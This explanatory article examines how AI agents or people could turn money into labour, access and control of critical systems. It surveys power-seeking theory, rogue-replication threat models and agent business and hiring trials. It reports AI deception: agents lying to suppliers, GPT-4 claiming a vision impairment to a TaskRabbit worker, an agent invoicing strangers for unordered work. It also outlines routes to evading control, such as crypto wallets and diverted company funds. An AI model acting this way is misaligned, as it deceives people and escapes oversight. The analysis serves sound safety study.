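# How wealth and influence could be used, by AI systems or by people, to gain control of critical systems

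## What the claim is and why an agent might gather resources

A long-running argument in AI safety and AI governance is that ordinary resources could be used to gain power over a society. Money can buy labour, access and political influence, which can help someone gain control of systems that everybody depends on. Whoever controls such a system can then use it to gain more resources. Writers on AI safety developed the argument for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It also applies to small groups of people who own AI systems or control their use.

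The systems at stake are critical systems: those whose failure or seizure would harm a whole society. Electric power, water, payments and communications belong here, as do military command and cloud computing, the rented data centres on which much other software runs. Taken apart, the argument has five links:

1. An actor obtains resources, such as money or computing capacity.
2. The actor converts them into labour, access or influence. Conversion means turning one resource into another, for example money into a day's work or a login.
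3. With that labour, access or influence, the actor reaches a critical system.
4. The actor keeps control of the system while its owners, the police or the state try to take it back.
5. Control brings in more resources, and the actor returns to the first link richer than before.

The last link in the argument introduces compounding, which is growth where each gain raises the rate or the chance of the next. Without that link, the argument would describe a single seizure, and only compounding could take an actor from a modest start to a dominant position.

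Each link needs its own evidence. Proof that AI systems can earn money doesn't show whether a grid operator could lock one out, and a sequence of steps that must all succeed is at most as likely as its least likely step. But an actor can join the sequence late. A cloud company already runs a critical system, and an AI agent (an AI model connected to tools that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one) might too. If a utility installs such an agent in its control room, the agent starts at the third link without having spent anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also allows for late entry in its chain of events from hazard to catastrophe and calls for a separate argument for each step.

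### Access, disruption and control

News of an attack on infrastructure can mean that the attacker gained access, caused disruption or took control, and these differ greatly in difficulty. A tenant who copies the caretaker's key to the boiler room of a block of flats has access. If he closes the gas valve, he causes disruption, and the flats stay cold until somebody opens it again. To have control, he would need to set the temperature in every flat, week after week, while the caretaker changed the lock, the landlord called the police and the gas company remained free to cut the supply at the street.

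Broadly, access is the ability to enter a system, disruption is the ability to interrupt it, and control is the ability to direct it while others try to stop you. Evidence that someone has one of these abilities is weak evidence that they have the next. An intruder may make money from disruption by demanding payment to end it or to refrain from it, but the income tends to stop once engineers have restored service. The steady return that the fifth link requires mostly depends on control.

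### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) proposed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, by which he meant tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His clearest illustration is the chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), which chooses actions only by how many wins against good players it expects them to produce. More computing capacity would let the robot search more positions, and money would buy chess books and tutoring, so acquiring both becomes a subgoal. Because theft doesn't count against an action by the robot's standard, Omohundro concludes that the goal of winning at chess gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks. By the same reasoning, it has a motive to prevent anyone from unplugging it, since it can't win games while unplugged.

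Money suits the example because it is so easily exchanged. The same sum could hire a chess tutor, a chemist or a lobbyist, so a system could find money useful for almost any aim, even before it had settled on a plan. In Omohundro's account, speed also matters, because a system that acquires a resource early can use it for longer and keep it from others. He also describes an opposing drive towards efficiency. A better search algorithm takes resources to develop only once but benefits the robot for as long as it runs, so a system short of resources may do better to use what it has more efficiently than to look for more.

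Saying that a robot "wants" something is shorthand. As Sienicki and Sienicki put it, a policy may favour actions that increase influence without the system wanting power in the human sense. The reasoning requires only that the system ranks actions by their expected results and that resources help produce the results it ranks highly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, which is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, including resources. His 2012 statement, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, claims that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom drew a far larger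 conclusion, which Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence*: "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

### Carlsmith's list of mechanisms

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) tried to explain how a motive to gather resources could lead to a method for gaining power. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep things that are useful for many different goals, such as money, computing capacity, allies or freedom from shutdown. He sets out a six-premise argument that power-seeking AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, to which he gave a probability of about 5 per cent in 2021 and more than 10 per cent a year later. He also lists eleven factors that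 would affect whether a misaligned system's bid for power succeeds. Four of them cover most of the steps from having money to controlling critical systems.

Carlsmith writes that an AI system could get money through theft, investment, selling products and services, or influence over people or organisations that are already wealthy. How much it could gather depends on its starting position, its abilities, and the constraints and competition it faces. Some of these methods are lawful, and he notes that a misaligned system's main way of gaining power could be largely peaceful, through selling goods and services that people want.

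Human labour matters to a system that cannot do physical work itself. Carlsmith lists four ways such a system could get people to help: paying them, including those willing to do illegal things; promising them wealth, power or health; persuading them, through deception or moral and ideological appeals; and coercing them with threats or blackmail. Only the first directly requires money, so a system with little money but great skill at persuasion might still find helpers.

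He uses "automated infrastructure" to mean factories, laboratories, vehicles, weapons and electrical grids that run with few people or none. Other things equal, he expects a misaligned AI system to find these much easier to control than infrastructure that needs human work. If a power station needs engineers on every shift, for example, those engineers can refuse to cooperate. He is most concerned about general-purpose robots and flexible automated manufacturing, because a system that controlled them could use them to make many other things.

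Carlsmith's category of social influence includes manipulating political debate, lobbying and capturing regulators, supporting particular candidates, companies or dictators, and steering research towards technologies the system could later use. It also includes sowing confusion and mistrust to weaken institutions that might otherwise respond. This kind of influence affects the fourth link as much as the second, because an actor whose opponents cannot agree on what is happening keeps control for longer.

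The other seven entries are capability enhancement, secrecy, hacking, computing capacity, technology development, coordination among copies of a system, and destructive capacity. Nearly all have limits. Hacking skill matters only relative to the defences of the time, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and large projects are hard to hide. Carlsmith offers the list partly to show that the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it is "non-trivial", so it is not meant simply as a forecast. Success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the ability of the system. The world would probably also have better tools for detecting AI misbehaviour than it had in 2021, and might well correct many of the failures it detected.

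### What more options guarantee

Behind the intuition that resources are useful stands a small piece of mathematics. Call a complete plan of action a policy, and write $V(\pi)$ for the result that an agent can expect from policy $\pi$, measured by its own standard. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of policies open to the agent now, and $\Pi_2$ a larger set that contains all of these and some new ones. Sienicki and Sienicki state the result as follows:

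$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi) \qquad \text{whenever } \Pi_1 \subseteq \Pi_2$$

The symbol "sup" (supremum) stands for the highest value that the policies in a set reach or approach. In words, adding feasible policies cannot lower the best attainable value, because the agent can still use every old one.

Suppose the chess robot has three policies, with expected wins of 40, 55 and 60 games a year. Someone then gives it the money to hire a tutor, who teaches it a fourth policy. If that policy is worth 70 wins, the robot's best expected result rises from 60 to 70. If it is worth only 50, the robot can ignore it and stay at 60. Gaining an option can't lower the robot's best expected result if it gives up nothing in return, because it can still use the policies it already had.

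However, an agent must give up something to get almost any resource. If the robot must earn the fee, and the work reduces its wins by 15 whatever it does afterwards, its best result is 70 minus 15, or 55, and it would have done better to keep playing. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which applies only when the old policies keep their old values, and here the work lowers them. Sienicki and Sienicki state this condition explicitly and name the responses of others as a further drawback.

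Detection is the response that matters most for the larger argument. Suppose the robot can steal the fee instead, without losing any time, and that discovery means permanent shutdown and no wins. With a probability $q$ of discovery, theft yields $70(1-q)$ expected wins against 60 for honest play, so theft is the better choice only if $q$ is below one in seven. Even a robot with no scruples would therefore leave a reasonably well-guarded bank alone. In Carlsmith's example of an easy correction, a laboratory notices that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. Theft becomes more attractive, however, if the prize is larger or the system is better at hiding.

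A trained system may not plan like this at all. The inequality applies to the best available policy, and training may produce one that is far from the best. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that rewarding a system during training does not establish that it pursues reward when in use. Only observation can settle whether a given system notices that money would help and acts on it.

Alexander Turner and colleagues went further in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), with a theorem that Thorstad restates. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, then consider every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. If one move leads to a region that offers a copy of every future another move offers, and perhaps more, then the first move is best under at least as many shuffles as the second. Shutdown leads only to more shutdown, so avoiding it is best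 under most shuffles. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

An earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, models resources directly. It describes a universe divided into regions and an agent that moves resources among them to get the most value overall. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, it prefers to strip that region when the resources would yield more value elsewhere. This result is hard to dispute, but it assumes indifference, so its relevance to people depends on whether an advanced AI system would be indifferent to the region where they live.

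### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than that power is useful, and that the leading defences of the stronger claim do not establish it. He separates three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as money, would help with many goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad argues that an agent with several values does not sacrifice all but one. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

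Thorstad then examines the leading arguments for the catastrophic version and finds none strong enough. The informal argument starts from misalignment. Developers reward systems for imperfect stand-ins for what they want, and systems apply what they learned in training to settings where it no longer fits. Thorstad accepts this but denies that errors like those observed so far, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests, come close to indifference to human disempowerment. He argues that language models understand instructions too well for the old examples to carry over. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the right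 moral reasons.

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. First, it concerns shutdown and keeping options open. Second, "power" in the theorem means only being well placed to reach one's goals, which might be saving the whales. Third, the threat looks easy to remove. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. By the theorem's method of counting, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. If that is absurd, because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are alike, then counting states is a poor guide to how the agent would behave.

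His last complaint is, to my mind's eye of any engineer, the most damaging, because it concerns how real systems come to have goals.

Nobody chooses a system's values at random. Thorstad uses himself as an example, assigning a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and minus 100 to robbing her. If those values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder are added as options, most ways of reassigning the values favour some crime, but that doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Thorstad (2024) had put the same worry in terms of design in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, arguing that a theorem that assumes nothing about the designers describes what could happen if they used no judgment, whereas the question is what will happen given the judgment they do use.

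Gallow gives him partial support. He finds that even for an agent with randomly selected desires, rationality favours choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve the agent's present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow's full list also includes preserving options, but not pursuing power.

The best reply to Thorstad is that only some AI systems need to seek power for the danger to be real. He attacks a claim about what a wide range of agents would be likely to do. Carlsmith's fourth premise, written five years earlier, is only that some deployed systems will meet some inputs on which they seek power in unintended ways, and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage. If companies run very large numbers of AI agents, a rare failure could be enough. Thorstad is right that very few people seek power over the whole world, but a few have sometimes been enough to do great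 harm. GPT-4o's answer is limited evidence because it shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan when a philosopher describes one, not how an agent behaves over a long task with tools and money. Carlsmith also warns that good behaviour in tests may reveal little about the objectives of a system that has reasons to look good.

A defender who replies by weakening "most" to "some" must still show that a few systems would go badly enough wrong, and must then explain how they would prevail against people, institutions and all the AI systems that do not share their aims. The argument then depends less on motive and more on its later steps. In one respect the defender has less to prove, since a system could seize a payment network and harm a whole society without coming near the disempowerment of humanity that Thorstad discusses. As things stand, instrumental convergence gives a good reason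 to expect that money would be useful to many goal-directed systems, and a much weaker reason to expect that most of them would try to take over anything.

### People who seek power

None of this theory is needed to explain why people might gather resources, since some plainly seek power and some of those lack the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. An AI system that faithfully serves such a person is not misaligned with its user, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended. Even a reader who rejects every argument that AI systems would seek power therefore has reason to ask what money can buy, how well critical systems resist a determined buyer, and whether AI labour could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation earlier seekers of power had to win.

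## How AI systems obtain money

Carlsmith's four routes to money (selling, trading, theft and influence over people who already have it) have different requirements. Selling requires customers and an account that can receive payment, and trading requires starting capital. Theft requires a poorly defended target and somewhere to put the proceeds. An AI system that relies on gifts needs somebody who wants to give. All four routes also require computing capacity, which somebody has to pay for.

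Researchers have tested selling far more than the other three, mostly in simulation.

### Selling to simulated customers

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave AI agents $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. The two founded Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, and built the test partly because many dangerous scenarios require an AI system to acquire capital. The agent had to find suppliers, order by email, stock the machine, set prices and pay $2 a day for the site. Each model had five attempts and was scored on its final net worth, which was its cash plus the value of unsold stock.

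Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average of $2,218. One person, who had five hours at the same task, finished with $844. Some Claude runs went very badly, and the worst ended with $476. The cause was usually a trivial mistake. An agent read the expected delivery date in an email, tried to stock the machine that morning before the goods had arrived, and treated the resulting error as a disaster. In one run, Claude declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still being charged, and emailed a complaint about cybercrime to the FBI.

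Scores have risen a great deal since then. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, agents again start with $500 but run the vending machine for a full simulated year, dealing with suppliers who overcharge or go out of business and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average final bank balances of $15,515 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for its cheaper GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times the best model's result.

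Some of the agents lied to get better prices. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another run, a supplier matched a quote that Opus had invented. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods it had not been charged for. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and Astra made the most money, so dishonesty was not necessary for a high score. Lying may earn less outside a simulation, where a wholesaler can call the supposed competitor or go to court.

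Most models fail when the business is more complicated. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, in which researchers at Princeton University gave agents a fictional software company with a million dollars and no customers. The agents ran it for 500 simulated days, setting prices, buying advertising and negotiating with large clients. They often had to wait weeks to see the effect of a decision. Most went bankrupt, and a simple set of fixed rules with no AI beat nearly all of them. *AutoVend* (2026) lists newer tests built around online shops and a supermarket, and warns that researchers can learn little from a final balance alone about why an agent succeeded or failed.

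### Selling to real ones

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small shop at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, sold items such as engraved tungsten cubes. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Claudius lost money at first, let staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

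The shop performed better in the second phase, after the team brought in a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). Because the team made these changes together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model. In a further trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom in December 2025, one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the business started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

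Agents that must find their own customers have done worse than these shops, which had customers walking past. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google thought up businesses and tried to run them at a profit in the real world. All 15 of the businesses tallied lost money, and the one with the smallest loss, $18, had sold nothing. Together, the 15 made 12 sales and lost $2,742.

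Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a harsher trial, in which seven agents were told to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Each received $300, a computer, an email address, a bank account and an account with the payment company Stripe. The only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. Together they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 real visitors, and almost all the agents chose to sleep for most of the time.

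Two of the agents responded to a lack of customers by billing strangers. One, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, had offered to audit people's software. When email providers blocked its messages, it sent 50 invoices through Stripe, totalling $12,350, for work nobody had ordered. In its recorded reasoning, the agent described this as a legitimate sales action. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

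Three days is very little time to start a business, and plenty of people would also have earned nothing. The trial is more useful for showing why the agents failed. Bottleneck Labs had already supplied the accounts, the identity and the computing capacity, so the agents lacked a product that anyone wanted to buy and a way to reach buyers without annoying them. Vending-Bench supplies both at the start by providing a vending machine at a site where people buy snacks, which probably explains much of the gap between its results and these.

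### Trading and theft

*What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, notes that automated systems already make financial decisions involving very large sums, and that some of these decisions have gone wrong and caused sudden market crashes. An AI agent that trades would compete with the firms that run those systems. Trading profits also depend on the size of the stake, so trading can earn far more for an actor that is already rich than for one that starts with a few hundred dollars. An agent that doubled one of Bottleneck Labs' $300 grants in a year, an extraordinary return, would have made an average of 82 cents a day.

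Theft doesn't have this limit. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Ronin Network, a cryptocurrency system from which hackers stole $624 million without anyone noticing for six days. People carried out that theft, but in December 2025 Anthropic and researchers from its fellowship scheme and the MATS training programme published a study that tested whether AI agents could do something similar. The agents targeted smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money by fixed rules. All the thefts were simulated on copies, so nobody lost anything.

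The researchers first tested the agents on contracts that thieves had already robbed. In simulations, the agents stole $4.6 million from the contracts that were robbed after the models' training data ended. This shows considerable skill, but somebody had already found a flaw in each of these contracts, and a thief looking for a target can't be sure that a contract has one. So the researchers also had agents search 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaw. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The search cost $3,476 with OpenAI's GPT-5, so a thief would have made a profit of $218.

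This thin margin could quickly grow or shrink. Better or cheaper models would raise it, while contract owners could reduce it by running the same search first and fixing what they found. A real thief would also have to turn the stolen cryptocurrency into something useful without losing it to an investigation, and the simulation did not include that cost.

### Gifts and backers

The best-known case of people giving money to an AI system is Truth Terminal, an account on X, created by Andy Ayrey, that posts text written by a language model. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it a $50,000 grant in bitcoin. That October an anonymous person launched Goatseus Maximus, a cryptocurrency token based on the account's running jokes. The account promoted it, admirers sent tokens to the account's wallet, and the holdings were soon worth more than $1 million on paper.

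The model had real influence, because it had an audience and its posts moved a market. But it couldn't spend the money without Ayrey, who controlled the wallet, even though headlines called the model a millionaire. The token's price also depended on fashion, and anyone selling a large share of such a token would probably push the price down before finishing the sale.

More often, the money comes from a company that wants to see what an agent will do. Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Observer reports that Luna manages two human employees. A single decision by two people gave Luna more than six times what the best model makes in a simulated year of selling snacks. Backers can also change their minds. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon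 Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running a Stockholm café for Andon Labs before a GPT model took over.

### Agents without an owner

Unlike the sponsored agents described so far, a rogue agent, one that runs without any person's control, would have to pay for its own computers and hide from anyone who wanted to switch it off. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, estimated what such agents could earn from a common fraud. In this fraud, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier by email and persuades a company to send a payment to the wrong account. If rogue agents captured 5 per cent of that market, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by this estimate. METR's researchers found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents.

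That estimate takes the size of a market and assumes what share of it agents would capture. METR had not observed an agent earning the money. Criminals already compete for the same victims, and companies would probably tighten their payment rules if losses rose. The figure is useful as an upper range for what agents might earn from crime, and it explains why governments began to test the separate skills an agent would need.

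The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench in April 2025 to test whether AI models could replicate themselves. It divided replication into obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), running copies on new computers, obtaining resources and keeping the copies going. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled with financial firms' identity checks.

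Banks and regulated cryptocurrency exchanges must by law verify their customers' identities. They ask for documents, an address and often a live picture, none of which an AI system has of its own. An AI system can create a cryptocurrency wallet on its own, but it will usually face an identity check when it tries to convert the contents into ordinary money. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures are poor evidence that a current model would fail too, because the models of 2026 are much more capable. The check also does little against an agent with a willing human partner, who can open the account for it.

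A letter that the security writer Bruce Schneier published in September 2026 suggests that other barriers may come first. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier presents the letter as written by a Claude agent that calls itself Tenner. Somebody had given the agent a server, a wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It was not allowed to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents, or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

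According to the letter, the agent never got far enough in twenty hours to face an identity check. Tests that tell people from machines kept it out of several websites. Others treated its internet address or new account as suspicious. Payment services and freelance marketplaces would have taken two days to release any earnings, and the agent had only one day. A market that offers tasks to AI agents let it in without any check, but the only task it could have finished in time required a stake of $13.27 for a prize of $10.50.

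The letter is an anecdote and may not be true. When a reader suggested that a person might be pretending to be an autonomous agent, Schneier answered "Possibly". The rules it describes also prohibited the deceptions that a rogue agent would be most likely to try, and the deadline meant that an ordinary payment delay was enough to make the agent fail. But the obstacles it describes are plausible, including the last one, which was that the agent had too little money to take the job.

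### What a day's computing costs

Providers charge for AI models by the token, a short piece of text. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives the model's price as $10 per million tokens that it reads and $50 per million that it writes. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, measured its writing speed at 33 tokens per second. An agent that wrote without pause would therefore produce about 2.85 million tokens a day:

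$$33 \times 86{,}400 \times \frac{\$50}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$143 \text{ a day}$$

That is about $52,000 a year, not counting the cost of reading. Reading can cost far more than writing because an agent rereads its earlier work at each step. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents read 274 million tokens and wrote 7.2 million. At Astra's list prices, the reading would have cost $2,740 and the writing $360. The actual bill was around $2,800, or roughly $133 per agent per day over three days, even though the agents were idle for most of that time.

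A business that needs only a few decisions a day is much cheaper to run. Andon Labs paid $810 for Astra to manage the vending machine for a simulated year, or $2.22 per simulated day. Over that year, Astra's balance grew by $15,015, or about $41 a day. The table compares that income with the cost of both patterns of work and includes the real trial.

| Pattern of work | Computing per day | Income per day | Left over |
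| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra, a few decisions a day (simulated shop) | $2 | $41 | $39 |
| Astra, writing without pause (same income assumed) | $143 | $41 | −$102 |
| Average agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial | $133 | $0 | −$133 |

An agent that runs its model all day must therefore earn at least $143 before it has anything to spend on labour or access, and no agent in these real trials came close to that. If real customers behaved like simulated ones, the careful shopkeeper in the first row would have about $14,200 left after a year, which is less than two months' rent on Luna's shop.

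The obvious way to increase the surplus is to copy the agent. A thousand copies, each with a surplus of $39 a day, would together have about $39,000 a day, enough to hire many people directly or through the new marketplaces where agents advertise tasks for humans. But each copy would need its own site and customers. When Andon Labs put GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 at the same location, their combined balances were 22 per cent lower than when each ran alone. Three agents are too few to predict the effect of running a thousand, but businesses that compete for the same customers would be expected to earn less.

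### Whose money it is

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own money. The money in these trials belonged to whoever set them up. Luna can direct $100,000 because Andon Labs owns the account and keeps Luna's card active, and Andon Labs can cancel the card at any time. Companies that sell AI models likewise own the proceeds of their systems' work, which is worth billions of dollars a year.

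Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, even if they don't legally own it, and software can hold a key. A court might rule that the money belongs to someone else, but it would have to find the wallet and get the key before it could do much about it. This makes cryptocurrency the most plausible store of wealth for a rogue agent, and it makes the exchanges where people convert it into ordinary money an important checkpoint.

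An AI system inside a company could probably get money faster by diverting the company's funds than by earning its own. An AI purchasing agent at a large firm might approve more spending in a morning than Astra made in its simulated year, without having to find customers or open an account. If such an agent were misaligned, the bank's identity checks would not stop it, because the firm would already have passed them. The agent would instead have to get past the firm's own spending limits, the requirement for a second signature on large payments, and an accountant who reads the invoices.

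## Paying people to act in the physical world

An AI agent with money can pay people to do physical tasks it can't do itself, such as carrying a parcel, opening a door or standing on a street corner. Payment is the first of Carlsmith's four ways of getting human help, and several websites have already built systems for it.

To hire someone, a customer posts a task, chooses a worker, receives proof of the work, such as a photograph of a shopfront or a receipt for a parcel, and pays. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people, holds the payment in escrow until the customer approves the proof. Software can take all four steps. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes agents that search worker profiles, book a worker and pay from a digital wallet.

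An AI agent that hires a worker can act physically through that person during the job. Krook (2026), in the law paper *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that the agent can also use the worker's senses, since a worker can report whether food smells bad before delivering it. The agent first needs a payment card or a login, which a human user normally supplies, so the obstacles to getting and holding money also apply to hiring people.

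### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of a model recruiting a person is from early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself. In one trial, it needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to tell people from machines, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

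In this trial, a tester suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report describes the trial in only a few lines, and many readers took it to mean that the model had hired someone by itself. The testers also prompted GPT-4 to reason aloud, and it concluded that it should hide being a robot and invent an excuse. The trial is good evidence that a 2023 model could deceive a worker in conversation, but not that it could find and pay one unaided, since the tester did by hand what RentAHuman's software now does.

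### What customers asked for on RentAHuman

The early tasks were mostly stunts. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports offers of $100 to hold up a sign in a crowded place saying an AI had paid for it, and $5 for photographs of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing".

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) made the first careful count in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the launch, they downloaded all 303 of the platform's public listings. Each listing's identifier shows how the customer connected. Customers had posted 204 listings through the ordinary website and the other 99 (32.7 per cent) through programmatic channels, which are meant for software.

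A programmatic post may come from a person rather than an autonomous AI system. The person might have written a short script that posts twenty jobs, or approved each message that a model drafted. Mehta and Deshkumar found further signs of automation, but an ordinary script could have left them too. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another customer told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the customer's own computer. The count could also miss some AI agents, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like a human visitor. Workers can't tell from the listings whether a customer is an AI, since 300 of the 303, including every programmatic one, described the customer as human.

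Two coders then read all the listings separately and marked those relevant to security. They disagreed about 24 and settled these by discussion. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 for this first judgement and 0.81 for sorting the marked listings into six classes of abuse.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median price per worker | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
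| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Telephone a public library and confirm its opening hours |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Open email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow a page |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Register with a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews as somebody else |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assist with one-time passcodes |

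Some requests are less alarming than the names of their classes suggest. An agent called Clawdia asked for someone to bring a man a cold soft drink at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30, and both coders marked the request as relevant to security. Krook quotes what appears to be the same advertisement, in which the drink is a Pepsi. Mehta and Deshkumar's interest in it is reasonable, because software had apparently specified a person, a place and a time without human review, but the delivery put nobody in danger.

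The number of abusive listings is also uncertain. The six classes add up to 35, but the paper counts 51 when it tests ways of screening them out, so the share is between 12 and 17 per cent. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse in about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where people hire people. The definitions may differ, but the comparison gives no reason to think that customers who use AI agents post more abusive work than customers of older sites did.

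The median price across all listings was $25 per worker, excluding two jokes priced at about a million dollars each. The paper's summary gives this figure as the median price of abuse, but most of the abusive work cost less. A customer who wanted many accounts or followers could still spend a good deal, because one listing can offer places for hundreds of workers.

For the screening test, Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules. One flagged listings that offered many places at low pay, and another flagged customers who moved the conversation to an outside messaging app. Together the rules flagged 52 listings, and the coders had judged only one of them harmless. This result overstates how well the rules would work in practice, because Mehta and Deshkumar had already read the listings they tested them on, and a careful fraudster would choose different words. The test still shows that the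 platform was letting through abuse that a very simple filter could have caught.

### How much work actually took place

Mehta and Deshkumar write that workers had filled 295 of the 303 listings, wholly or in part. Their breakdown by status rules this out, since 168 listings were still open and 50 were cancelled. The 295 appears to be the number of filled places rather than listings, with 194 of those places in nine listings. The listings offered 12,049 places in all, so workers would have filled 2.4 per cent of them. The paper's breakdown by channel gives a lower rate, 0.8 per cent.

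Even a listing marked "completed" might not have employed anyone, since 35 of the 37 listings with that status recorded no filled place. One possible reason is that customers could get the work done without accepting an application. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the customer never accepted the application and so never owed any money.

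Reece Rogers, a reporter for *WIRED*, fared no better. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how he offered his labor at $5 an hour and heard from no agent. He then looked at a job that paid $110 for taking flowers to Anthropic. When he hesitated, the customer, apparently an AI agent, sent him ten messages in a day. According to the technology news site devby, the order was a person's publicity stunt for a start-up. Rogers also paid for a taxi to pick up some flyers, but found none when he arrived.

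By the end of May, RentAHuman listed more work. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and removed advertisements and other posts that asked for no work, which left 779 tasks. Of these, 48.5 per cent required action in the physical world, 37.1 per cent required a photograph as proof and 30.9 per cent required proof of the worker's identity. But 404 of the 779 were already cancelled, and YeckehZaare could not see whether anyone had done or been paid for the rest. Two rival marketplaces had almost no listings.

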